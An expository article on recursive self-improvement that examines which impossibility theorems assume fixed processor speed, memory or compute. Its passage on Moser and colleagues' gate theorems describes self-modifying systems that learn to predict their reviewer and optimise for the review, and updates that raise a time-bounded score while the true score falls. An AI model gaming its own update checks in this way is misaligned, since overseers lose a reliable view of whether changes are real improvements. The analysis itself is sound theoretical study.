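# Self-improving AI and hardware change: which theorems on recursive self-improvement depend on fixed computing resources

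## What self-improvement theorems hold fixed, and how hardware can change

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a system improves itself, including the part of itself that makes the improvements. A program that rewrites its own code to run faster is improving itself, and the improvement is recursive if the program also rewrites the procedure it uses to find such rewrites. Computer scientists and writers on artificial intelligence have tried to prove how far this process can go. Some of their results depend on a fixed-resource assumption, meaning that processor speed, memory or total computing power stays the same while the system improves. In practice, hardware can change, because owners buy faster computers and a capable enough program might design one.

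*On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) gives a short proof by contradiction that a program cannot edit itself into solving a problem it could not already solve. Suppose a program R cannot solve a problem X, but R edits its own code and the edited version solves X. Since R did the editing, R could solve X after all, by editing first and solving afterwards, which contradicts the assumption. This argument considers only changes to R's code. R could also design a faster chip, which a factory builds and R then runs on.

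Whether the proof still applies depends on what "cannot solve" meant. If it meant that R would never reach the answer however long it ran, the proof still applies, because R's old machine could have slowly simulated the new chip and reached the same answer. If it meant that R could not solve X within a day on the old chip, there is no contradiction. R might spend a year designing the new chip and then solve X on it in an hour, even though the old chip still could not solve X in a day. If the new machine also has a network connection and the answer to X arrives over it, the proof does not apply on either reading, because R did not produce the answer alone.

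The theorem still holds for machines of the speed it assumes, but it applies to the improving system only if that system still runs at that speed.

### Basic terms

A program is a finite list of instructions. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) treat a trained model's saved weights and the code that runs them as one program. They give each program a number, since any finite string of bits can be read as a number. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, consists of a finite table of rules and a tape of unlimited length, on which it reads and writes one symbol at a time. A very small one might move right along its tape, change every 0 to a 1, and halt at the first blank.

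Running time is the number of steps a program takes before it halts. Finding one name in an unsorted list of a million takes up to a million comparisons on a fast chip or a slow one, though the fast chip makes them in less time. Memory is the number of bits the program has to keep at once. A program that adds up a column of figures keeps little more than the running total.

A question is computable if some program always halts with the right answer, however long it takes and however much memory it needs. For example, a program can determine whether any given whole number is prime, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever halt. An oracle is an imagined device that answers questions of a given kind, possibly ones no program can answer, such as whether an arbitrary program halts. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*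 (Lu, 2026) also treats a database, or a teacher who answers queries, as an oracle.

A closed system receives no information from outside while it improves itself. *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (Schaul, 2024) describes a closed system containing a program, a proof checker, and a collection of theorems and conjectures. The program writes proofs, earns a reward for each new one the checker accepts, and builds up a store of reusable lemmas, while an observer outside waits for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers. Schaul's definition is stricter than the usual one because his closed systems have no outputs either. A program with no outputs cannot send a chip design to a factory, so a system that includes chip manufacturing is closed in his sense only if the factory is inside it. Under the usual definition, a program could send out a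 design and later run on the finished chip, though test measurements from the factory would count as information coming in.

Writers disagree about how much recursive self-improvement should cover. Schaul requires only that an agent's outputs can become its later inputs. Yampolskiy wants a system that "gets better at getting better". He suggests reading RSI as "Recursive Source-code Improvement" to avoid arguing over what "self" means once most of the code is new. Taken literally, that excludes the chip. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and sorts them by what the system improves: its behaviour in use, its training, its evaluator, or the research process. It has no category for improving the machine the system runs on.

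### Where time and memory stand in a result

Many proofs set no limit on time or memory. Lu studies the set of all yes-or-no questions that a system could settle, given some source of answers, and lets a computation run for any length of time as long as it ends. He proves that no number of rewrites to the system's solver, evaluator and improver adds a question to that set. The system can still become far more useful, and Lu correctly warns that the theorem does not limit practical improvement. In his example, an agent stores answers in a growing table and so answers more and more questions quickly, although it could have settled each of them eventually from the start.

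An argument can also omit hardware because its author chose not to study it. Schaul leaves compute (the quantity of calculation available) and memory out of his main argument, reasoning that if both keep growing exponentially, any shortage will be temporary. He also lists an agent's substrate (what it runs on) among the elements that learning does not affect. He therefore assumes that the system will have the hardware it needs, but not as a result of its own learning.

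Other results contain an explicit bound of T steps or m bits. Moser and colleagues consider an automated gate that accepts or rejects proposed updates. If each candidate gets at most T steps, and both the number of candidates and the time for generating each one are capped, exhaustive testing will find an improvement whenever the list contains one. An improvement here means a better score within T steps. Suppose T is a trillion and the chip performs a billion steps a second, so each test takes about 17 minutes. Doubling the chip's speed does not change the theorem. The chip's owner can either finish each test in half the time or double T and catch improvements that only show up after the trillionth step.

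A memory bound can change even famous impossibility results. Powell (2009), in *Alan Turing's results are profound, but not relevant here*, relayed to a mailing list a published theorem that the halting problem is unsolvable only for computers with infinite memory. A machine with m bits in all, and no input, has at most 2<sup>m</sup> distinct states, so after that many steps it has either halted or returned to an earlier state, from which it will loop forever. Checking for this is impractical for all but very small machines, because each added bit doubles the number of states, and 1,000 bits already give more states than there are atoms in the observable universe. The checker also needs more memory than the machine it checks. Still, Turing's result applies to machines with no memory limit, and it doesn't rule out a program that decides halting for all machines of a stated size.

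Growth models can hold a resource fixed implicitly by including it in a constant. The simplest such model is dI/dt = aI, where I is the system's capability and dI/dt is the rate at which it rises. Capability then doubles every (ln 2)/a units of time. The constant a combines everything else that affects the growth rate, including hardware. If compute alone sets the pace, a chip twice as fast doubles a and halves the doubling time. If the system keeps designing better chips, a is no longer constant, so the formula for a fixed doubling time no longer applies. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, avoid this problem by modeling compute as a separate quantity that rises with capability and capital, up to a ceiling set by chip fabrication and deployment schedules.

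Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a program that rewrites itself once it has proved the rewrite useful. Even with unlimited resources, it must skip improvements that it cannot prove useful. *Goedel Machines* adds that a realistic version must also skip those it cannot prove useful within its available time and space.

### Five changes to the machine

Hardware change means any change in the physical machine a system runs on. Turchin (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, lists four routes: higher serial speed, more hardware working in parallel, specialised accelerators, and new types of electronic component. This list sorts changes by how someone achieves them. For reading theorems, it is more useful to sort them into five kinds by their effect on a computation.

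A faster processor carries out the same steps in less time. Accelerators mostly change only speed too. Quantum computers also fall into this group because an ordinary computer can simulate them, although the simulation appears to take exponentially longer on some problems. More memory lets a program hold more at once, which brings a real computer closer to a Turing machine with its endless tape, though the real computer's memory is always finite.

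Adding machines allows more work to be done at the same time, but it does not expand what can be computed in principle, because one machine with enough memory can simulate a thousand by running their steps in turn. In practice, the increase in speed depends on how well the work can be divided. A thousand computers can test a thousand candidate programs at once, but they cannot run a long chain of steps a thousand times faster if each step depends on the one before.

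A new camera, laboratory instrument or network card may add almost no computing power and still supply facts that no amount of calculation would have produced. Turchin classifies data acquisition as learning, but the sensor is hardware. Computer scientists have long known how to model such additions. Aaronson, in *The Toaster-Enhanced Turing Machine*, points out that a Turing machine needs a toaster to toast bread and communication devices to communicate. Lu shows formally that an agent that only forwards its questions to an outside source can answer whatever the source can, without any change to its own code.

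Another kind of hardware change would be adding a device that computes something no program can, such as the halting box, but nobody has built one. Yampolskiy reports the computer scientist Jiří Wiedermann's view that such machines are possible in theory but that no one can implement them, because the information they would need is itself uncomputable. Improving ordinary chips would not produce one either, because, as Lu notes, a service that runs on computable operations cannot act as an exact oracle for an uncomputable question.

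A real upgrade usually combines several of these changes. A new data centre has faster chips, more memory, more machines and probably a better connection to the outside world, so anyone working out how it affects a theorem has to consider each change separately.

| Hardware change | Proof that allows unlimited time and memory | Proof with an explicit bound | Growth equation with a resource constant |
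|---|---|---|---|
| Faster processor | No effect | Theorem unchanged; a larger T becomes affordable | The constant can rise |
| More memory | No effect | Theorem unchanged; a larger m becomes affordable | The constant can rise, if memory was the bottleneck |
| More machines | No effect | More steps and more candidates per day | The constant can rise, as far as the work divides |
| New channel of outside information | Possible effect, if the proof assumes a closed system | Possible effect, on the same condition | Possible effect, if data limits growth |
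| Device that computes what no program can | Possible effect, if the proof covers only programs | Possible effect; steps may no longer measure the work | Unknown; no measured rate exists |

The three entries are "no effect" because the proofs assume unlimited computing time, and no chip can supply more than that. They therefore hold on every chip, contrary to the common intuition that a faster computer must at least somewhat weaken a proof about what computers cannot do. For the same reason, they are of little use for predicting what a given machine will manage by next year.

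### Mahoney's question

The debate over recursive self-improvement (RSI) included both hardware upgrades and proofs that self-improvement has a limit as early as June 2008. In *Is there a model for RSI?*, Mahoney (2008) asked SL4, a mailing list about smarter-than-human AI, for a simulated world in which agents make themselves more intelligent. He ruled out genetic algorithms that use an outside test to select the winners, and agents that receive outside information on how to improve. In a follow-up five days later, he explained that the parent must have sole authority to judge its children.

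Among the arguments in favour, he wrote that raising machine intelligence "should be a straightforward hardware upgrade". Among the arguments against, he listed the claim that a Turing machine cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity. An object's algorithmic complexity is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. The two arguments concern different properties of a machine. Doubling a computer's memory may help it a great deal but adds almost nothing to its algorithmic complexity, because "the same again, with twice the memory" is a very short description.

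Replies on the list nearly reached this point. Peter de Blanc objected that the complexity claim was false as worded. His counterexample was a machine that outputs a copy of itself with the model number raised by one. Its line of descendants is infinite, but only finitely many machines have any given complexity or less, so some machine in the line must produce a successor more complex than itself. Thomas McCabe (2008) granted this and gave the corrected theorem, in which the complexity of an output cannot exceed that of the program plus that of its input plus a small constant. He then argued that this limit hardly matters. A billion PCs probably have a complexity within a few orders of magnitude of a single PC's, but their usefulness differs by much more. He added that any real device takes in input of enormous complexity.

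Mahoney later used the complexity argument to prove that the complexity of the nth program in a self-improving sequence grows no faster than the logarithm of n. Yampolskiy included that bound in his 2015 collection of limits, which ranges from the speed of light to undetected bugs that accumulate over generations. He also includes two points in favour of hardware. If certain classes of problem are as hard as most computer scientists believe, he writes, better solutions to them will come from "additional hardware resources not higher intelligence". He also reports a suggestion by the AI researcher J. Storrs Hall that an AI would do better to earn money and buy improved hardware or software than to improve itself directly, which would mean competing with companies such as Intel. It is unclear whether buying a chip would satisfy Mahoney's rule against outside help, because the chip teaches the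 buyer nothing about how to improve but contains someone else's design work.

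## Proofs that set no limit on time or memory

Lu's proof that self-revision adds nothing to the questions a system could eventually settle starts from a definition with no clock in it. A decision task is a set D of whole numbers, such as the primes, and a program decides it by answering correctly, for every whole number, whether that number is in D. Let A stand for whatever source of answers the system may consult. Lu writes D ≤<sub>T</sub> A if some program that can consult A always halts with the right answer, and he defines the class

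C(A) = {D : D ≤<sub>T</sub> A}.

C(A) includes a task even if the program for it needs ten billion years and a planet-sized memory. If A holds only facts that a program could compute, C(A) is the set of all computable yes-or-no questions.

The proof replaces the changing system with a program that never changes. Lu describes the whole system at a given moment as one finite string, which contains its solver, stored data, evaluator, improver and the interpreter that runs them. A computable rule, which may consult A, turns each string into the next. If the improver rewrites itself, the new improver is part of the next string. A fixed program can therefore write down the starting string, apply the rule repeatedly, and print the answer when the system stops. This program gives the same answers as the system, however many times the system rewrites itself, so every task the system ends up able to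 decide was in C(A) from the start.

The one condition is that the system must also compute the choice of each revision. For any single yes-or-no question, either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" gives the right answer. If something outside the system always picked the right program, the combination might decide an uncomputable task even though each program was computable, because the choice itself would be uncomputable.

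### A chip the system designed itself

Suppose the system designs a chip, a factory builds it, and the system moves onto it. Lu accounts for added resources with a join, a single source that combines two. If E is the new source, then

A ⊕ E = {2n : n ∈ A} ∪ {2n+1 : n ∈ E},

so even numbers carry questions about A and odd numbers carry questions about E. A system with the new chip can decide at most the tasks in C(A ⊕ E), where E encodes the chip's answers. But if a program with access to A could have worked out all those answers, then E ≤<sub>T</sub> A, and C(A ⊕ E) equals C(A).

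A system that designed a digital chip has the circuit diagram, so it can simulate the chip gate by gate on its old processor. If the simulation runs a million times slower than the chip, a job that takes the chip an hour takes the old processor about 114 years. The simulation may also need more memory than the old machine has. The definition of C(A) allows the extra time and memory, so the class does not grow.

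The same goes for an endless line of chips, each designed on the one before, as long as a program generates the designs. Lu gives an example of what goes wrong otherwise. Each device in the line either always answers "yes" or always answers "no", so any one of them is easy to simulate. But if their order follows an uncomputable set, the line as a whole determines what belongs to that set, which no program can do. Self-designed chips cannot produce this result, because a program determines their order.

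Preloading a chip with answers does not enlarge the class either, since a program can contain any fixed finite string. A chip that ships with a billion solved cases of the halting problem would be useful, but it would not change C(A).

It follows that no system of this kind can decide the halting problem, however often it rebuilds itself. It can still make guesses that are eventually right. For every program, it guesses "never halts", runs the program, and changes the guess to "halts" if the program stops. Each guess changes at most once, but no general procedure can tell when a guess is final. With a chip a thousand times faster, the system corrects a wrong guess after one hour instead of a thousand. If the program never halts, running it faster still does not confirm the guess.

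### Oracle-like devices and random bits

A device that answered every halting question would enlarge C(A). Lu says that anyone claiming such growth must show that some task lies outside C(A), that the new resource decides it, and that the new resource still supplies everything A did. The first is hard to show in practice. One program's failure at a task proves little, since C(A) covers every program anyone could write. Testing the device would not settle the matter either, because a lookup table could produce any finite list of correct answers, so the owner would need a convincing theory of how the device works. The device also could not solve the halting problem for programs that use it.

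A source of physical randomness, such as a circuit that samples thermal noise, is a stranger exception but easier to build. Lu counts a fixed infinite random tape as an additional oracle. There are far more infinite bit sequences than programs, so a random one is almost certainly uncomputable, and C(A) grows. The system can then answer questions about the tape, such as whether its millionth bit is a one, but it gains nothing on questions that don't refer to the tape. Moser and colleagues cite a 1956 result by Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro that a coin-flipping machine decides only what an ordinary program can decide if it halts with probability one and its chance of error stays below some fixed number under one half. Random bits can still make some programs faster or simpler.

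### Why no automatic test accepts exactly the improvements

A self-improving system also has to judge its own proposals. In their Theorem 1, Moser and colleagues prove that no test that always halts can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. They give each program p a score J(p), which is 1 if p halts and prints 1 when given the input 0, and 0 otherwise. A program q improves on p if J(q) > J(p). The test, V(p,q), must always halt and output 1 to accept q as the replacement for p or 0 to reject it.

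1. Suppose that a perfect test V exists.
2. Let p be a program that prints 0 when given the input 0. Then J(p) = 0.
3. Write a program q that, on input 0, runs V(p,q) and does the opposite of what the verdict calls for. It prints 0 if V accepts it and 1 if V rejects it.
4. This requires q to refer to its own code. The logician Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that this is possible: for any computable recipe f that turns program numbers into program numbers, some program e behaves exactly as f(e) does. Here f(e) is the program that runs V(p,e) and prints the opposite.
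5. Since V always halts, so does q.
6. If V accepts q, then q prints 0 and J(q) = 0, so V has accepted something that is no improvement. If V rejects q, then q prints 1 and J(q) = 1, so V has rejected a real improvement. Either way V is not perfect.

A faster computer gives the same verdicts sooner, so q still defeats the test. The owner could use the extra speed to run a more thorough test W, but the same construction yields another program that defeats W. A gate with a halting oracle could test ordinary programs perfectly by asking whether a program halts on input 0 and, if it does, running it and checking the output. But if the candidates can also consult the oracle, they can again run the gate inside themselves, and the same proof applies.

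Moser and colleagues extend the theorem to any score that differs between at least two programs and depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. A program that gives the same answers a thousand times faster therefore gets the same score, so it does not count as an improvement. The theorem does not cover a score with a deadline, because such a score also depends on speed.

Theorem 2 applies even when a search program only has to find one improvement rather than judge every candidate. No search program that always halts can return only real improvements and also return one whenever the list of proposals contains one, even if it can read the code that generates the list. The list that defeats a given searcher starts with a program that is an improvement exactly when the searcher does not choose it, followed by endless copies of the old program.

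Randomness does not help either. If a gate flips coins and gives the wrong verdict with probability at most one third, a deterministic program could run the gate on every possible sequence of flips and take the majority verdict. For a gate that flips 40 coins, that takes about a trillion runs, but Theorem 1 sets no limit on time. The program would therefore be a perfect test, which the theorem proves impossible.

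The problem is easy if one of the two requirements is dropped. For example, a gate that rejects every update never accepts a bad one. A more useful gate accepts an update only if a formal proof shows it is an improvement. Moser and colleagues show that any such gate misses infinitely many real improvements. A program can list every update that has a proof in a given formal system, but no program can list every real improvement, because it would have to recognise every old program that will never print 1, including those that run forever. Better hardware lets a program go through the list of provable updates faster, but it doesn't make any more updates provable.

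These are worst-case results. Each gate fails on at least one program built to make it fail, but the proof does not show how often a gate would fail on the proposals it actually receives. Moser and colleagues say that useful gates remain possible in restricted settings. They see the practical counterpart of q in systems that learn to predict their reviewer and optimise for the review. Keeping the gate's code secret makes q harder to find, though q still exists. The theorem does not cover a gate that consults a person, because such a gate is not a program.

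### How much complexity a program can pass on

The corrected complexity theorem that McCabe gave on the SL4 list has a short proof. Write K(p) for the algorithmic complexity of a program p, and suppose that p, run without input, prints another program q. Take the shortest program that prints p, and put a brief instruction in front of it: run what follows, then run whatever that prints. The combination prints q. Its length is K(p) plus the length c of the instruction, and the shortest program that prints q can't be longer than that. So

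K(q) ≤ K(p) + c,

where c depends on the programming language but not on p or q. If p prints the design of a chip, the same limit applies to the design.

The nth program's complexity exceeds the first one's by at most about log<sub>2</sub> n bits plus a constant, much less than the n·c bits allowed by applying the limit of c bits once per generation. This is because a single loop can start from the first program, run each program to get the next, and stop at the nth. Only n has to change from case to case, and writing it in binary takes about log<sub>2</sub> n bits, plus a few to mark where the number ends.

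A billion generations add about 30 bits, which is less than four characters of plain text. Hardware a thousand times faster could run a trillion generations in the same time, which would add about 10 more bits. None of the descendants of Peter de Blanc's machine with the rising model number is better than the first, yet the machine adds nearly all the bits allowed, because for most values of n, specifying model number n takes about log<sub>2</sub> n bits.

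Yampolskiy summarises the definition of improvement that accompanies Mahoney's own version of the bound. A goal is a function G that gives every number a score. A program P's score at time t is the score G gives to the number P outputs after t steps. P has the goal G if its score never falls as t increases and has no maximum. Roughly, Q improves on P if both have the goal and Q scores higher in the same time. Each program prints its successor when given the input −1. If every successor improves on the program that printed it, the first program counts as recursively self-improving.

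By this definition, every program with a goal does better on a faster chip, even without rewriting itself, because the chip runs more steps per hour. Mahoney acknowledged a similar point in a message quoted in Denis (2008), *A model of RSI*, where he agreed that his definitions did not distinguish a program that rewrites itself from a simple program with a goal. Denis had argued that the line between program and data is arbitrary, so a program that rewrites its own code gains at most the memory the old code took up. In reply, Mahoney listed what he would still count as self-improvement, including "Computer aided hardware design of faster computers."

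Mahoney counted designing a faster computer as self-improvement, although his bound barely reflects this kind of improvement. Yampolskiy took the bound to mean that a self-improving program could gain very little knowledge. This is right if knowledge means algorithmic complexity, but algorithmic complexity is a poor measure of what a program can do.

*Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* responds to a Twitter user who had argued that self-improvement is impossible. He reasoned that a more intelligent program predicts more of the world, so it must be more complex, and therefore a less intelligent program cannot output it. The post rejects the claim that a more intelligent program must be more complex. An ideal reasoner might be quite a short program, while a bad one can be very long, because its particular mistakes take many bits to describe. A commenter gives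 the example of predicting the path of a ball thrown on the Moon. A program that stores the starting position, the velocity and the strength of gravity, and computes a parabola, is shorter and predicts better than one that stores a hundred points along the path and draws straight lines between them.

A program that copies a million random bits from a noise source into its successor raises the complexity by about a million bits, far more than a trillion generations of self-improvement without input could add. This doesn't violate the bound, because the noise is input, but the added complexity doesn't make the successor any better.

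Another commenter reduces the impossibility argument to the question of why a machine would build other machines if it can only build ones it could already simulate. The reply given there is that the built machine can run much faster than the simulation. This seems right, and it is the main reason the complexity bound implies so little about hardware. For example, a short program can go through all possible proofs in order and stop at the first one that proves Fermat's last theorem, so that proof has low complexity. The search would take extremely long, but a machine fast enough to finish it would have a proof that mathematicians spent centuries looking for, with hardly any added complexity.

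However, one of the comments cites a proof that a program must be highly complex to learn to predict every sequence up to a high level of complexity. The bound matters for such a program, at least until the program receives data.

### Training on one's own output

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, apply a related idea to language models. Such a model assigns probabilities to possible texts. Call these probabilities Q, and suppose a successor with probabilities R trains only on text that the first model wrote. Standard training penalises the successor for giving low probability to the text it sees, and the average penalty is

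H(Q) + D<sub>KL</sub>(Q‖R).

The first term measures how unpredictable the text is, and the successor can't change it. The second measures the mismatch between the two models and is zero only when R = Q, so the best possible successor is an exact copy. More computing power, for example from a faster chip, brings training closer to that copy.

In practice the copy is also slightly worse, because the successor learns from a limited sample. Zenil and colleagues analyze a simple case in which each generation replaces the probabilities with the frequencies in N samples from the last. They measure diversity as the chance that two random draws differ, and on average it is multiplied by 1 − 1/N each generation. With a thousand samples per generation, about 37% of the diversity is left after a thousand generations. New hardware could slow or speed up this loss, but it wouldn't make the model better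 either way. Drawing a million samples per generation would preserve 99.9% of the diversity over the same thousand generations, while running a thousand times as many generations with the original sample size would leave almost none.

The remedy is a signal from outside the model. In the simplest version, each generation mixes a share of some outside reference into the current probabilities. This share may shrink towards zero, as long as the shares add up to infinity, so Zenil and colleagues reject as too strong the claim that it must stay above some minimum. With shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the original error shrinks to one part in t + 1 after t generations, but with shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, it never falls below half its original size. Because the result depends on the total amount of correction, a chip that runs more generations per day helps only if the outside data keep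 up.

The outside signal can come from a nonhuman source, such as the rules of chess or a proof checker. A program that rewrites its own code and times the result on a real machine also gets an outside signal, since its own expectations don't determine the measured time. A second language model is a more doubtful judge. In a test they call exploratory, Zenil and colleagues had 26 models predict sequences of digits, and found that one component of their errors was more alike within a model family (correlation 0.47) than across families (0.29). They also ran a small experiment in which a system that learned from its own output became perfectly consistent with itself, but its measured performance stayed flat. With independently verified observations, it kept improving.

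According to the paper's subtitle, self-improvement and the singularity "Are Not Near" without the construction and testing of explicit models such as programs or equations. The mathematics supports a narrower claim, because it covers only a system that trains solely on its own output, and few researchers rely on that. Chen and colleagues found that nearly all of the papers in their survey describe improving a system against a fixed, external evaluator. For those systems, the argument is a reason to examine the evaluator closely, but it sets no limit on how much they can improve.

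### Speed and information

Zenil and colleagues also explain why a faster machine can seem to learn something from nothing. The data-processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory, states that calculation cannot add information about the outside world to what the data and background knowledge already contain. But a slow machine may get at only part of what is there. Suppose a ball is in one of 1,024 boxes, so that finding it is worth 10 bits. A machine with time to open 512 boxes finds the ball half the time and gains 10 bits. The other half of the time it rules out half the boxes and gains one bit. That makes 5.5 bits on average. In general, opening b of n boxes gives

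log<sub>2</sub> n − ((n − b)/n) · log<sub>2</sub>(n − b)

bits. A chip that opens every box in the same time gets all 10 bits, and no chip gets 11.

In real problems, a slow machine can leave a very large part of the information in its data unused. A factory's sensor logs, for example, may already contain the cause of a fault that nobody has had the computing time to find. In that case, faster hardware would help as much as new information.

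Sometimes the data do not determine the answer. Lu gives an example with a hidden rule. A teacher looks at the last three binary digits of a number, adds up some of them, and reports whether the sum is odd. There are eight possible rules, one for each choice of digits to count. Two yes-or-no answers can separate at most four possibilities, so in the worst case any learner needs at least three questions, however clever it is and however much it rewrites itself between them. Even three questions are not enough if they are badly chosen. Suppose the learner asks about 3, 5 and 6, and hears "even", "odd" and "odd". The third answer followed from the first two, so two rules still fit. With only those answers, a computer of any size can do no better than guess between the two rules, but a person with pencil and paper who also asks about 1 can work out which is correct.

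## Proofs that set a limit on time or memory

A closed computer with 40 bits of memory in total and no source of randomness must fit its program, its data and its place in the program into those 40 bits. Forty bits can hold 2<sup>40</sup> different patterns, about 1.1 trillion, so the computer can have at most that many distinct versions. If every version has to be better than the last, none can appear twice, and the improvement must end within 1.1 trillion rewrites. With m bits the limit is 2<sup>m</sup>. Outside input would not raise the limit, because anything the computer stores from it must fit in the same bits.

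A faster processor only reaches the limit sooner. At a billion rewrites a second, the computer runs out of versions after at most 18 minutes, and a chip a thousand times faster runs out in about a second. Ten more bits of memory multiply the number of versions by 1,024, so the faster computer would take up to about 19 minutes to run out.

In practice, the limit stops mattering even for small machines. A machine with 89 bits could have rewritten itself a billion times a second since the Big Bang without running out of possible versions. Ordinary computers have billions of bits, so they would run out of time long before they ran out of versions. The argument proves that endless self-improvement needs memory that keeps growing, but whether physics permits such growth is a separate question.

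### Searching under a time limit

The theorem that no automatic test accepts exactly the real improvements depends on programs that may run forever. Moser and colleagues' Theorem 3 rules out such programs with three limits. Each candidate program may run for at most T steps, the list contains B candidates, and generating each one may take at most T<sub>E</sub> steps. The bounded score J<sub>T</sub>(p) differs from J(p) only in that p must print 1 and halt within T steps to score 1.

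The search program first runs the current program for up to T steps to find its bounded score. It then generates the candidates one by one, skipping any that takes more than T<sub>E</sub> steps to generate. It runs each of the others for up to T steps and returns the first with a higher bounded score than the current program. This search always halts, and any program it returns raises the bounded score. If every candidate can be generated within T<sub>E</sub> steps and at least one raises the bounded score, the search finds one that does.

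The self-referring program that makes every unlimited test fail does not work here. It would have to run the search inside itself and then do the opposite of the verdict. The search takes more than T steps, so the program runs out of time and scores 0.

The search takes about T + B(T<sub>E</sub> + T) steps at most. If T and T<sub>E</sub> are each a billion and B is a thousand, the search takes up to about two trillion steps, or 33 minutes at a billion steps a second. A chip a thousand times faster would finish in two seconds. The owner could instead let the search run for 33 minutes on the faster chip and test a million candidates, or raise both time limits to a trillion steps.

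A larger T lets the search find slower improvements, and it can also reverse an earlier decision. Suppose the search replaced p because p had not finished after a billion steps, but p would have printed 1 at step two billion. If T is raised to two billion, p and its replacement both score 1, so the replacement was not an improvement.

Moser and colleagues point out that the three limits can be any functions that a program can compute, not just constants, so the theorem also covers a machine whose budget doubles every year on a known schedule. However, no computable schedule makes the bounded score agree with the true score for every program, because such a schedule would give a perfect test.

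Proposition 2 in the same paper shows that the bounded score can also rise while the true score falls. Suppose there are ten tasks, and the true score is the number a program eventually solves. The original program solves all ten but idles for T + 1 steps before each answer, so its bounded score is 0. The next version solves one task immediately, still idles before solving eight others, and never solves the last. Its bounded score is 1 and its true score is 9. Each further update makes the program solve one more task immediately and stop solving another. After five updates both scores are 5, and a test that uses the bounded score has accepted every update.

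This construction works for every finite T, because the idle time can always be made longer than the limit. But for a program that already exists, a large enough budget exposes the loss, in this case a little over 2T steps. Moser and colleagues therefore suggest using a fixed budget in each round and occasionally testing again with a larger one. They leave open how fast the true score can fall if the system proposing the updates adapts to the schedule of larger tests.

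A hardware change also matters if the time limit is in seconds. Suppose that after the fifth update, the owner installs a chip that is a thousand times faster. The original program could now solve all ten tasks within the limit, while the current version still solves five. The updates have discarded the program that would have done best on the new chip, so there is a good reason for a system to keep its old versions if better hardware is expected.

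### What a thousandfold speed-up buys

A faster chip can handle larger problems, but how much larger depends on how the running time grows with problem size. In *Computers and Intractability*, Garey and Johnson (1979) measure a problem's size by its input length n, the number of symbols needed to write it down. They call an algorithm polynomial-time if its running time never exceeds some polynomial in n, such as n² or n³. They call all other algorithms exponential-time, including those that take 2<sup>n</sup> steps.

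Suppose a computer performs a million steps a second and has an hour for each problem.

| Steps needed for size n | Largest n in an hour | Largest n on a chip 1,000 times faster | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | 3.6 billion | 3.6 trillion | 1,000 times |
| n² | 60,000 | 1.9 million | 32 times |
| n³ | 1,532 | 15,326 | 10 times |
| 2<sup>n</sup> | 31 | 41 | 10 more |

If the running time is n<sup>k</sup>, the new largest size N satisfies N<sup>k</sup> = 1,000·n<sup>k</sup>, so N is 1,000<sup>1/k</sup> times n. If the running time is 2<sup>n</sup>, then 2<sup>N</sup> = 1,000·2<sup>n</sup>, so N = n + log<sub>2</sub> 1,000, or about n + 10. The gain in the last row is a fixed amount, so it matters less when n is larger.

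*Orders of Magnitude*, a web page that reproduces figures from Garey and Johnson's book, gives running times for a computer of fixed speed. An algorithm that takes 2<sup>n</sup> steps needs 35.7 years for n = 50 and 366 centuries for n = 60. On a chip a thousand times faster, n = 60 would take about 37 years, slightly longer than n = 50 took on the original computer.

A better algorithm can increase the size of problem a program can solve far more than a faster chip can. If a program finds a way to solve in n³ steps a problem that used to take 2<sup>n</sup>, the largest case it can solve in an hour on the same machine grows from size 31 to size 1,532. But a better algorithm may not exist. For example, nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities, and most computer scientists expect that there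 is none.

More hardware helps only a little with such problems. A computer with time to check every route through 20 cities could check every route through 22 if it were a thousand times faster. Intelligence can help too, although Yampolskiy claims that better solutions will come from more hardware and not from higher intelligence. Garey and Johnson advise anyone facing such a problem to look for fast algorithms for special cases, algorithms that are usually fast, or answers that meet most of the requirements. A more intelligent program might be better at finding all of these.

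The same arithmetic applies to testing an agent through interaction. Moser and colleagues show that their bounded search still works in this setting if the agent has finitely many actions and observations, a fixed number of rounds, and a step limit for each action, and if the probabilities and rewards are fractions that a program can compute. With ten possible observations per round, each extra round can multiply the number of histories by ten, so a chip that is a thousand times faster may extend the test by only three rounds.

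### An agent that runs every short program

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected reward. It considers every program that could be producing its observations and gives a program of l bits the weight 2<sup>−l</sup>, so shorter programs count more. No program can compute AIXI's choices exactly. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2007) describes a computable version, AIXI(t,l), that chooses among programs of at most l bits running for at most t steps per cycle, where a cycle is one action and the observation that follows it.

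Before acting, AIXI(t,l) checks whether each string of l<sub>P</sub> bits proves that some program never overestimates the reward it can expect. It keeps the programs that have such a proof and are at most l bits long. In each cycle it runs all of these programs, and each outputs an action and an estimate of the expected reward. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate. If a program has not finished after t steps, its estimate counts as zero.

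Hutter proved that, for any limits t, l and l<sub>P</sub>, AIXI(t,l) always claims at least as high a reward as any single program within those limits. A larger machine allows larger limits, so the guarantee covers stronger programs. Hutter expects the agent's behaviour to approach AIXI's as all three limits grow without bound.

The time a cycle takes is proportional to t·2<sup>l</sup>, because there can be up to 2<sup>l</sup> programs to run. With a chip a thousand times faster, the owner can multiply t by a thousand or add ten bits to l, which is little more than one character of text. Suppose l is 100 bits, about twelve characters, and each program runs for one step. At a billion steps a second, one cycle could take 40 trillion years, or 40 billion years on the faster chip.

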